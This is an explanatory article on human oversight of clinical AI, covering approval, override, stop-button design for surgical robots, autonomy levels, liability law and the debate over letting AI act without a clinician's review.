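# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous clinical AI: when removing human intervention may improve safety, and how stop buttons should work

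## Who decides, who checks and who can stop the machine

Clinical AI is software that helps care for patients by reading scans, recommending drugs, adjusting pumps or controlling robots that cut and stitch. Some of these systems only advise a clinician, some act while a clinician watches, and a few act without anyone reviewing the individual case. The prevailing view in medicine is that a clinician should stay in charge to catch the machine's errors, but a clinician who can intervene can also reject a correct decision, react too late, or stop a procedure at a moment when stopping injures the patient. These risks differ a good deal between, say, a blood-test reminder and a surgical robot.

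In an invented case, a robot is sewing up a cut in an artery in a patient's leg. The surgeon has approved the plan and clamped the artery on both sides of the cut, and she now supervises from beside the table with the stop button under her hand. Halfway along, she sees the needle go in at an angle she did not expect.

If she doesn't press the stop button and the robot has lost track of the vessel wall, the next stitch may tear the artery, or catch the far wall and sew it shut. If she presses it, the arms freeze with the needle half through the wall and the cut half closed. The leg below the clamps stays short of blood while somebody frees the instruments, works out which stitches will hold and finishes by hand. If the clamps had already come off, the patient would be bleeding through the gap. The needle's angle may also have been right, because the vessel had shifted and the robot had corrected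 for it, in which case stopping the robot caused the whole injury.

A rough calculation can compare the harm she would risk by pressing the button with the harm she would risk by leaving the robot alone. Let p be the probability that the robot is going wrong, H the harm if the error runs on, r the share of that harm which a stop would prevent, and S the harm that stopping does at that moment. Leaving the robot alone causes an average harm of p × H. Pressing causes an average harm of S + p × (1 − r) × H, where the second term is the harm that the stop comes too late to prevent. Pressing is therefore better only when p × r × H is greater than S. With invented values of 10 for H, 2 for S and one half for r, she should press only if she puts the chance of an error above 40%. A few seconds later, with the stitch tied, S might have fallen to 0.5, and pressing would be justified at any chance above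 10%.

She has a second or two to decide, and she doesn't have these numbers. The robot's designers had more time, and they could have lowered S by having the button make the robot finish the stitch and hold the edges together, which would do less damage than freezing it. A safe state is a condition in which the device can remain for a stated time without unacceptable risk to the patient. A critical phase is a part of a procedure in which halting or changing control is itself likely to cause harm. Lawmakers have noticed the problem too. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) records that, under the European Parliament's draft of the EU's AI Act, overseers were not to interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance".

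### Three arrangements and one insulin dose

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An **autonomous system** carries out a clinical task without a person approving each case.

One task can pass through all three. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital patient with diabetes has a blood glucose of 14 mmol/L and a target of 8, and that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about 2. The software divides the gap of 6 by 2 and gets 3 units.

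With a human in the loop, the software recommends 3 units of insulin and a doctor must confirm the dose before the patient gets it. She may know that the patient is about to miss lunch for a scan, and cut the dose to 1. She may also be busy on another ward for forty minutes while the patient's glucose keeps rising. Or she may accept the software's dose without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias.

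With a human on the loop, a pump delivers the 3 units unless a nurse, following the readings from her desk, stops it. If the sensor is faulty and the true glucose is 5, the insulin may be in the patient before she reacts. Suspending the pump will not remove that insulin, so she has to give sugar.

A closed-loop device measures a patient's condition and adjusts treatment by itself. An autonomous insulin pump, for example, measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts the insulin through the night without anyone checking the separate doses. It should still hand the patient over to a clinician, which is called deferral, when the sensor drops out or the readings leave the range in which the hospital has permitted it to act. People therefore remain involved even when nobody approves a dose. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health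 Systems*, make the same point about the automated systems they describe, where staff set the rules for escalation in advance and still handle the cases that come back to them.

Definitions vary most for the middle category, "on the loop". The EU's expert group on AI, whose definition Laux follows, considers a person on the loop if they monitor the system's overall operation. Poursoltan and colleagues define the oversight as asynchronous, so staff may review an action shortly after it happens. That can work for an appointment reminder call, since somebody can correct a mistake the next morning, but a patient whose artery is being sewn needs a person watching at the time. Poursoltan and colleagues also count only health-system staff as the human, not patients. Under their definition, an insulin pump at home may have nobody on the loop, even though its wearer can switch it off at any moment.

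Requiring approval before an output takes effect also separates advice from action. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, gives the example that software that drafts hospital orders for a clinician to approve has less agency than software that places them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* divides advice into informing and recommending, and treats executing as a third mode. For the diabetic patient, software could display the glucose, propose 3 units of insulin, or deliver them. The review cautions that these modes do not form a universal scale of risk, since the consequences depend on the task, the setting and whether anyone can reverse the result. A recommendation to stop a vital drug, shown to a clinician who nearly always agrees, could well be more dangerous than a pump that makes tiny adjustments by itself.

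The software's capability does not determine which side of the boundary it falls on. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* states that a highly capable system still has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its output before anything happens.

### Approving, overriding, stopping and taking over

"Oversight" covers at least four powers, and a clinician can hold one of them without the others.

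**Approving beforehand** means that nothing takes effect until a person agrees. Laux calls these people first-degree overseers because they can change the original decision. Second-degree overseers come in afterwards, for example to check the system's logs, and can only correct the decision. Approvers need enough time and information before the act, and their approval covers only what they saw. A surgeon who approves a robot's plan for cutting a bone has agreed to the path but has not judged each cut as it is made.

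**Overriding** means replacing the system's decision with another, as the doctor does when she enters 1 unit in place of 3. To do this well, she needs a better answer of her own, and suspecting that 3 is wrong is not enough. The system must also allow the override. Laux gives the example of aviation, where some manufacturers built "soft automation", which a pilot can override, and others built "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error. An insulin pump that blocked any dose above a fixed ceiling, whoever entered it, would be a modest medical example of hard automation.

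**Stopping** the system asks less of the person, who only needs to have a doubt. The general term is an interrupt, which means any user action that pauses, ends or postpones what the system is doing. Its weakness is that it leaves the patient in whatever state the machine had reached, and it may halt less than people assume. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes an invented case in which a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and an AI agent has postponed their blood test. As the deadline for the test approaches with nothing confirmed, separate supervisory software bars the agent from postponing it again or changing the dose. The patient keeps taking the tablets, and a clinician still has to decide whether the dose is right.

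A stop can also be partial. Liu and Liu propose four permission states for an agent: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only, and human control. In the warfarin case, an agent that can no longer change treatment may still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations. They add that a sufficiently serious trigger may call for suspending consequential actions immediately, skipping the intermediate states.

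**Taking over** is the passage of control from the system to a person during a task, and it demands the most of that person. They have to know what the machine has already done, have the skill and instruments to continue, and take responsibility for the patient. Liu and Liu consider a takeover complete only once the receiving clinician has reconstructed what happened and accepted responsibility for what is outstanding, so acknowledging an alert is not enough. In the artery case, the surgeon can stop the system with the button, but nobody is controlling the repair until she has hold of the needle and knows which stitches are sound.

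Laser eye surgery shows that a person can have some of these powers without the others. *Surgery 4.0* (2026), a paper on the future operating room, describes how the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence under supervision. The surgeon approves, watches and can halt the laser, but could hardly finish reshaping the cornea by hand. If a rule required only "human control" of such a machine, its designer would not know whether the surgeon had to be able to approve the procedure, watch it, halt it or take it over.

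### Autonomy belongs to a task in a setting

*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) notes that surgical procedures are rarely either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, and that researchers increasingly assign autonomy to single tasks or subtasks. This is a reason not to describe a whole product as autonomous. During a knee replacement, for example, the surgeon supervises for about ten minutes while a robot mills bone by itself, but she performs the rest of the operation, including making the incision and closing the wound.

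Even within one task, a single label leaves out a lot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who approves, overrides and answers for the result. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeons' work with robots, gives a more practical list for each automated function, including the conditions under which it may run, its known failure modes, the handover plan, the right to override and the name of the accountable supervisor. Either approach would make it harder to sell a robot on its most impressive task alone.

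The setting matters as much as the task. An intensive care patient on an insulin pump has a nurse a few metres away, while a patient asleep at home alone with the same pump has no one. Liu and Liu make the general point that the same action by an agent takes away more of the remaining chance to put things right where laboratories, transport or urgent care are slow. They also warn that restricting what the machine may do can itself cause harm where no clinician is available in time, so slow care is not always a reason to automate less.

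### The scale for surgical robots

Surgery has the most settled vocabulary for degrees of autonomy. It is based on four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The International Electrotechnical Commission set these out in a 2017 technical report, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022). The table follows *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which builds on six levels that Yang and colleagues proposed for medical robots. A surgeon may supervise at any level.

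| Level | Who plans | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, by preprogrammed actions | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans | Surgeon selects or revises | Robot | Robot |
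| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, but the surgeon must approve | Robot | Robot, which may ask for help |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot, without prior approval | Robot | Robot |

The levels do not exactly match the three arrangements. At levels 3 and 4 the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and, if she watches, on the loop while the robot carries it out. Level 4 differs from level 3 partly in who picks the plan. A level 4 robot must also be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon never intervenes, including when it has asked her to. Lee and colleagues surveyed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, where the surgeon moves the instruments through the machine, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4.

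Other papers classify the same equipment differently. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts surgeon-driven robots at level 0, alongside open surgery. *Surgery 4.0* puts both laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot, the TSolution One, at level 3. By the definitions in the table, level 3 seems right for a machine whose surgeon validates the plan and then supervises the milling, but a reader who sees "level 4" in a brochure or news story needs to know which scale it uses. Lee and colleagues also grade each robot by its highest ability, and they concede that the level is not a complete measure of risk, because risk depends on the procedure. A level 2 action next to a large artery may well be more dangerous than harvesting hair follicles, which one of their three level 3 robots does.

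### Three views

Opinion on when the clinician should stay in the loop falls into three camps. The first wants a clinician to approve every consequential decision. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". EMSA, a group of European medical students, also opposes releasing medical AI from mandatory human oversight. The second camp would remove the clinician where the machine does better alone. Emanuel and Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that people in or on the loop are likely to make superior AI worse, but they limit the claim to five cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis and choosing tests. The medical reference service epocrates notes in its summary that physical procedures keep clinicians in the loop regardless.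 The third camp, which includes Liu and Liu, favours limited autonomy, in which AI may act alone only for stated tasks, patients and conditions, and everything else goes to a person. The camps disagree on five questions: whether a clinician's review makes the machine's results better or worse, how systems that already act alone have performed, whether a surgeon can take over in time, whether designers can make an interruption safe, and what the law requires when human oversight conflicts with the duty under EU device law to reduce risks as far as possible. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, describes that oversight as the ability to understand, monitor and, where necessary, intervene.

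## The case for a clinician's approval of every consequential decision

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the main professional association of US doctors. In June 2026 its policy-making body, the House of Delegates, opposed letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover treatment, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. The same week, the medical journal JAMA published Emanuel and Khosla's essay arguing for AI alone. In response to the essay, the AMA's John Whyte told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

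TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the AMA gives physicians five responsibilities in the framework: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, helping design care that uses technology, making sure the technology is safe and fair, and preparing the next generation of doctors. The AMA wants physicians to remain responsible for decisions even where a machine does much of the work beforehand, but it does not ask them to keep every task they perform today.

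The European supporters are mostly defending the EU's AI Act. EMSA, the medical students' group, appeals to the precautionary principle, which roughly means holding back from something that may do serious harm until it has been shown to be safe. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, written by three academics in March 2026, opposes a proposal to move medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk section. They point out that EU device law deals mostly with manufacturers, while the AI Act also requires hospitals to monitor the AI they use and train their staff. Without those duties, they argue, clinicians lack clear guidance on when to question the AI. Medical devices did stay on the high-risk list, according to *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, by the law firm Sidley Austin. Neither group explicitly asks for a clinician to approve every decision, and a person who watches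 and can intervene might satisfy them.

Supporters of approval give four main reasons for it, and these would fare very differently if machines became more accurate than doctors.

### The patient's values

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. But they think treatment is different because it has no single correct answer, and somebody has to choose which risks a particular patient should run.

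Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can take a drug that gives an average of 14 months of life, much of it in hospital, or another that gives 11 months, mostly at home (the figures are invented). Software that maximises survival recommends the first drug. Even if both figures are right, that may be the wrong drug for someone who wants to spend her remaining time with her grandchildren. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) follow the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino in dividing clinical judgment into what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for the patient. They think AI can help to list the treatments, but the last question needs a clinician who understands what the patient cares about.

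This argument holds even if the machine predicts more accurately than any doctor. But it only shows that someone must find out what the patient wants. Software could ask her too, and could perhaps spend more time on it than a busy doctor. Patients can also decide what they want once and leave the details to a machine. Once a diabetic patient has agreed to a glucose target, her values have little bearing on whether the pump should deliver 3 units of insulin or 2.8. The argument therefore seems strong for choosing a cancer drug but weak for approving each insulin dose.

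### Facts outside the record

The doctor in the earlier insulin example cut the dose because she knew that her patient was about to miss lunch. Records leave out many such facts. A patient may have quietly stopped taking his tablets, or have no way to get to the clinic for blood tests. Parsons and Rodman add that trials and guidelines lean towards the kinds of people researchers study, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial did not measure. They conclude that departing from the technically correct answer is "often good medicine".

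If this claim is right, patients should do better when a clinician can adjust the output, and a trial could test this. The claim is also a reason to be careful with comparisons that use written cases, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter.

The clinician's advantage may not last, since software that talks to patients could also ask them about details such as lunch. Some approvers don't have it even now. A doctor in her office who clears a queue of recommendations for patients she has never met has about as much information as the software, and possibly less.

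### Someone to answer for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman see accountability as the doctor's lasting role, by which they mean taking responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision afterwards. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that a clinician cannot pass responsibility to AI, however well it performs. In their view, a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and AI does none of these things.

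Part of this argument is another claim about results. UVA Research News quotes Parsons and Rodman as saying that a clinician who must answer for the outcome weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again thinks about preserving the relationship. That is plausible, although fear of blame can also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests.

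The other part of the case concerns what patients are owed. An injured patient may want a person to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even if the machine made fewer errors than any doctor. The public may feel this way too. Polling suggests that more adults are open to AI in health care if a human conducts the final review, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

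It is less clear that answering for a decision requires approving it beforehand. The head of a hospital laboratory can answer for machines that process thousands of blood samples without looking at each result. A clinician could similarly answer for an insulin pump by choosing it, setting its limits and investigating its failures. Parsons and Rodman, however, consider ownership real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. The laboratory arrangement does not meet that standard, but neither does a doctor who approves whatever appears on her screen.

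### An independent check on rare failures

A machine that is nearly always right may still fail badly on an unusual patient, and a clinician might notice. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, c the share of those errors that she corrects, and w the share of the machine's correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces the total number of errors only when e × c, the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, is greater than (1 − e) × w, the share in which she introduces one.

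Suppose a machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and the clinician catches half of its errors. She prevents 10 errors, so her review causes more errors than it prevents if she overturns more than 10 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1%. If a better machine is wrong in only 2 of 1,000 cases and she still catches half of its errors, she prevents one, and the limit falls to about 0.1% of the correct decisions. The case for an independent check therefore gets weaker as the machine improves.

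Supporters can reply that some errors do far more harm than others. If each of the better machine's errors did 50 times as much harm as a wrong overturn, the clinician could overturn about 5% of its correct decisions and still do no net harm. Two of the risks on EMSA's list, discriminatory bias and models that drift as conditions change, fit this argument quite well because either could harm many patients in the same way before anyone noticed, while one doctor's bad habit mostly affects her own patients.

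All of this assumes that the clinician forms her own opinion. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that oversight needs competence and independence, not just the formal presence of a human. A clinician who reads the machine's answer first and then looks for reasons to agree with it may catch almost none of its errors. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that "false confirmation", in which a clinician uncritically accepts the AI's agreement with a first impression, causes errors in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions. The independent check also need not come from a clinician, and a second program that used different data could perhaps do part of it.

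### Who is liable when the output is wrong

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. After one wrong dose, the patient might sue, a medical board might investigate the doctor, the hospital might review why it bought the software, and a regulator might reconsider the product. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" to mean a failure to assign these responsibilities clearly or carry them out, not a complete absence of applicable law.

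**A clinician approved the output.** Suppose a doctor approves 3 units of insulin when 1 was right. In an ordinary negligence claim, a court asks whether she took the care a competent doctor would have taken. She is an obvious person to sue because approving the dose made it her decision, and pointing to the software's recommendation probably won't be a complete defence. The hospital may share the blame if it gave her no training or no time, and so may the manufacturer if the software was defective.

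Doctors are understandably worried about liability. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of physicians used AI professionally, and clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in it. The AMA published its own liability framework in late October. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework covers decisions, actions and failures involving AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses.

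Under a separate AMA framework from earlier that month, responsibility should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). If the doctor knew about the missed lunch and approved 3 units anyway, much of the responsibility would be hers. If a faulty sensor had misread the patient's glucose and the doctor's screen gave no sign of it, more would fall on the manufacturer.

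On 9 November the House of Delegates went further, committing the AMA to campaign for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

The liability shield for refusals is hard to defend if it is unconditional. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who firmly support human control, accept that it would be a failure of professional responsibility to refuse, without justification, a tool that demonstrably reduces error. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" for the related question of when a professional can reasonably be expected to use a validated AI capability. Suppose the software recommends the right drug, the doctor refuses it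 without a good reason, and the patient suffers. The patient might have nobody to claim against, because the vendor's product worked and a broad shield would protect the doctor.

When an insulin pump adjusts a dose overnight, a court has no doctor's decision about that dose to examine. A patient who was harmed would have to bring a claim against the manufacturer, or against the people who chose the pump, set its limits and were supposed to monitor it. According to Axios, the US has largely not addressed who would be liable for AI errors.

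The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, makes one of these claims easier. Sidley explains that the directive expressly recognises software as a product. Once member states have put the directive into national law, an AI component of a surgical robot may be the subject of a strict liability claim, even if it complied with device law and the AI Act. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. National law still governs claims against a careless doctor or hospital.

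The directive weakens the argument that a patient needs an approving clinician to have somebody to sue. A gap may remain, though, because software can be wrong in a particular case without being defective. If a manufacturer has disclosed that its system errs in 2% of cases, a patient in that 2% may struggle to prove a defect, and she has no clinician's decision to challenge. Compensation would also not give her the clinician Parsons and Rodman think she needs, one who can explain why the decision was right for her.

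### Blame without control

Requiring approval can also be unfair to the clinician. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which can protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

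A doctor who has to approve 120 outputs an hour has 30 seconds for each. If she misses an error, the hospital and the manufacturer can both cite her approval, even though it gave the patient very little protection. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs or have too many to review.

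Supporters of approval can answer that the clinician should have real control. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would prohibit forced automation, require traceable and explainable outputs, and leave final authority with the clinician. KFF reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. The AMA's principle that responsibility should match control would also shift some of the blame from the doctor with 30 seconds to the hospital that set her workload, although the AMA's guidance is not binding.

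But real control takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, the same 120 outputs would take a doctor ten hours to review. Supporters have to say which decisions are consequential enough to need approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might only need to audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls before anything happens. That is a sensible start, but treatment includes every small adjustment by an insulin pump.

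The AMA seems to have shifted its position on this. Whyte began his August remark about physicians in the loop with "As it is today". In October the AMA wrote that AI's clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", as Kallur reports, and that authority and oversight can change with performance and risk. This is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that a physician must approve every consequential decision, and it is close to the case for limited autonomy.

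### Oversight after launch

Hospitals may also do less to maintain oversight than the approval view assumes. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and initial testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review or its authors, so readers cannot easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight.

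The headline claims more than this finding supports, because a study can omit oversight that the hospital carries out. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found that 32 reported only technical performance, with nothing on workflow or adoption. Only four reported how often clinicians overrode the alerts, with rates between 12% and 38%. Clinicians in the other studies may also have rejected some of the output without it being reported.

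Ongoing oversight is also different from approving individual cases. Yesil is mainly concerned with whether clinicians' observations reach the people who maintain the software. A hospital could have no formal way to pass on these observations even if its doctors approved every output, so the finding does not show that the software acted without their approval.

The missing feedback does matter for the claim that a clinician's approval catches rare failures. If a hospital doesn't record how often its clinicians overrule the software and who turned out to be right, it cannot tell whether their review prevents more errors than it adds. A regulator's approval of the product doesn't replace these records, since *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, cautions that market authorisation is not sufficient evidence of safety in a particular setting.

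*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* gives more direct evidence from Britain's National Health Service, though from only two deployments. The researchers applied a readiness checklist to both retrospectively. When the systems went live or began their pilots, preparations for data governance and purchasing were relatively complete, but staff readiness, local validation, and rules for monitoring and stopping the AI were less so. The scores are rough because the researchers did not formally assess whether different raters would agree. One of the recurring problems that informed the checklist was that staff had no clear way to escalate a disagreement with the AI. A doctor in that position can reject the output for her own patient, but the software may repeat the mistake with the next one.

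## The case for removing the clinician where the machine does better alone

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel, Khosla and two co-authors, argues that for some tasks AI alone will provide better care than physicians who use AI. Many enthusiasts for medical AI hold the opposite view. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians who use AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

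According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the argument for removing the clinician excludes physical procedures. It also excludes radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from five cognitive tasks. Suppose a man comes in tired and thirsty. Somebody has to ask the questions that bring out his recent weight loss, list the conditions that could explain his symptoms (a differential diagnosis), choose tests to tell them apart, prescribe the treatment that guidelines recommend, and then manage his diabetes for years. Each task turns information into a decision, so software could in principle do all five without touching him. The fourth task covers only treatment that follows guidelines, so it excludes choices like the one between the two cancer drugs in the earlier example.

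The second premise is that AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at all five. Much of the support comes from tests on written or acted cases. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google researchers compared their system AMIE with primary care physicians in 159 acted consultations, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists two more of the essay's examples. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, at lower cost, but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

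The third premise is that once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, adding the physician lowers performance. Emanuel and his co-authors base this on studies comparing AI alone with AI plus a clinician, and offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to check it.

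The earlier calculation showed that review does less good as the machine improves. Emanuel makes the same point in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases and a physician overrides it ten times, at least nine of the overrides replace a right answer.

The essay also draws on chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program has complete information about the position, while a medical system may lack facts missing from the patient's record.

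Emanuel and his co-authors, quoted in Axios, forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real-world use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Even if the systems are ready by then, hospitals might still lack permission to use them or a way to get paid for doing so.

The second premise does not establish the condition in the third. An AI that merely rivals physicians is not "consistently superior", and a physician might well improve its results. The conclusion therefore follows only for tasks where AI is clearly better than physicians in the conditions where patients would encounter it.

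### The authors' commercial interests

Three of the four authors have business interests in health care or AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary care company that would benefit directly if regulators accepted the argument. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a growth equity firm with a health care portfolio. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is Emanuel's research assistant.

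The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would be happy for someone without conflicts of interest to write a rebuttal, provided that JAMA applied the same rule to essays on drugs and devices. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to check the studies behind the essay, most of which other people ran. But Google's researchers ran the tests of AMIE, so some of the evidence also comes from a company with something to sell.

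### Diagnosing emergency patients from their records

A study of emergency diagnosis, published in *Science* in spring 2026, comes closer to ordinary practice than the acted consultations. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes a random sample of patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers asked OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians for second opinions on these patients at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had produced them. When asked to guess whether an answer came from a human or an AI, they chose "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

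The table gives the share of the preprint's 79 cases in which each produced the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, the model was right for nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. By admission, when everyone had more information, its lead shrank to three patients. The published paper covers 76 cases, according to Hoodline (2026), so its percentages may differ slightly. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession.

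Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". This partly answers the complaint that AI succeeds only on tidy written cases, but it does not show that the model could run the department. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often centre more on whom to treat first, where to send the patient and what to do immediately than on the accuracy of the diagnosis.

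They also tested a sister model, o1-preview, on written teaching cases to see what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, such as a torn aorta, it would list at triage. It listed a median of 92%, which was not significantly more than physicians listed in an earlier study.

Rodman accepts much of the second premise but rejects the conclusion. He and Andrew Parsons argue that doctors must keep responsibility for choosing treatment.

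### MIRA and the simulated emergency department

In June 2026 *Nature* published two papers on systems that go beyond diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works in a sealed-off copy of a hospital's record system. It can question a patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and arrange admission. A second language model plays the patient, using only the history doctors recorded for a real patient. The physicians in the comparison questioned the same simulated patients and could order the same tests.

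MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of 574 cases across eight diseases. It missed 2 of 148 appendicitis cases but was right in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA scored 87.8%, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a separate group of two board-certified physicians and four residents (doctors still in training).

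The treatment results were also good, although the samples were smaller. A board-certified physician examined MIRA's orders for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions, no allergy errors and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. Of 468 prescriptions, 15 gave the wrong route, such as by mouth when the drug should go into a vein. In another test, on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), MIRA admitted everyone who needed a hospital bed, but also 6 of the 20 embolism patients who could have gone home. These errors are cautious, but in a full hospital they would take beds from other patients.

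Ferber and colleagues' choice of cases limits what the comparison can show. They kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the doctors who treated these patients were generally close to the right diagnosis by admission. The 78.1% score came from other physicians, who used an unfamiliar interface to question a chatbot, and it may understate what physicians achieve at work. The filter also removed many of the confusing cases in which an autonomous system might do the most good or the most harm.

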